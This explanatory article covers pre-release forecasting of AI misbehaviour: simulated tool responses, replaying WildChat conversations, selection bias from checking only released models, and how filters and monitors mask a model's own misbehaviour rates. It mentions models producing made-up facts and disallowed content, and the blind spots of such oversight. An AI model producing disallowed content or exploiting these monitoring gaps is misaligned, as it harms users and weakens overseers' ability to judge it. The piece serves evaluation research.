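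Tool use is also risky to test before release, because a coding agent may issue hundreds of commands that change files or contact other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent. In a separate study of 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had a copy of the code, records of past responses and read-only access to some services. However, the simulator and the judge both relied on GPT-5.4, so they may have missed the same flaws.

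### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors cannot see a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether a public collection, WildChat, could take their place. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. These users probably withheld their more sensitive requests. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

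Five OpenAI models answered roughly 100,000 of these conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll used the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the answers to forecast the rates in real use. The real rate was within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the forecast in 95% of cases, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would usually mean a real rate between 1 and 110. Because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, such forecasts can separate common faults from very rare ones, but they can't show whether a new model is twice as bad as the old one. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, while those from recent private conversations were off by 1.75.

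Compared with the other categories, forecast errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most connected with tools and long tasks. People in 2023 were not asking chatbots to do that kind of work.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found any fault in their answers to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in a published comparison based on Petri, the automated auditing program, the two rankings correlated at 0.97. That is surprisingly high, because Petri tests for rare and serious misconduct in invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly detect common faults, such as made-up facts. All the models were already on the market, and the agreement might be weaker for a narrower range of models.

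### Forecasts that nobody can check

The fifth step of Deployment Simulation, comparing the forecast with real use, is possible only if the company releases the model. Every forecast that Williams and colleagues checked this way therefore concerned a model that OpenAI had judged fit for release. If a simulation predicts frequent misbehaviour and the company withholds the model, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. OpenAI can replay conversations with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved, but it has no record of public use to compare with the result.

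Seeing outcomes only for released models can make a sound method look biased. Suppose that every candidate would misbehave 20 times per 100,000 replies, that a simulation forecasts 10 for half of the candidates and 40 for the other half, and that the company releases a model only if its forecast is below 30. All the released models then have a forecast of 10 and a real rate of 20. The company would conclude that the simulation always gives half the real rate, although it gives double the real rate for the candidates that weren't released. If the company then doubled all future forecasts, it would predict 80 for half of its candidates.

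In the GPT-5.4 results, 12 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one was right to the nearest tenth. Selection would tend to make forecasts too low, but chance or a flaw in the simulation could also explain the pattern, and results from one model are not enough to tell which is responsible. Developers can collect somewhat less biased evidence by also checking forecasts for models used only internally, since the standard for internal use may be lower than for public release.

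### The model and its safeguards

A deployment record describes a model together with the instructions, filters and monitors that companies add to it. Sheahan and Carroll ran both their simulations and their measurements of real use with OpenAI's full set of safeguards, so their rates show how the whole system behaves, which is what its users need to know.

These outcomes show much less about the model itself. Suppose one model writes disallowed content in 200 of every 100,000 replies and its filter blocks 95% of those replies, while another does so in 50 and its filter blocks 80%. Users of either system see 10 such replies per 100,000. If both companies then release their models for download without the filters, the first model will produce disallowed content four times as often as the second. The filter adds another stage of selection, because a blocked reply never reaches anyone and so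 never leads to a complaint or an incident.

A model's recorded rate of misbehaviour can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates in a typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between models, partly because OpenAI kept updating the instructions and other settings. A company that wants to know whether a new model is better aligned than the last should test both on the same conversations, first with the same safeguards and then with the safeguards turned off.
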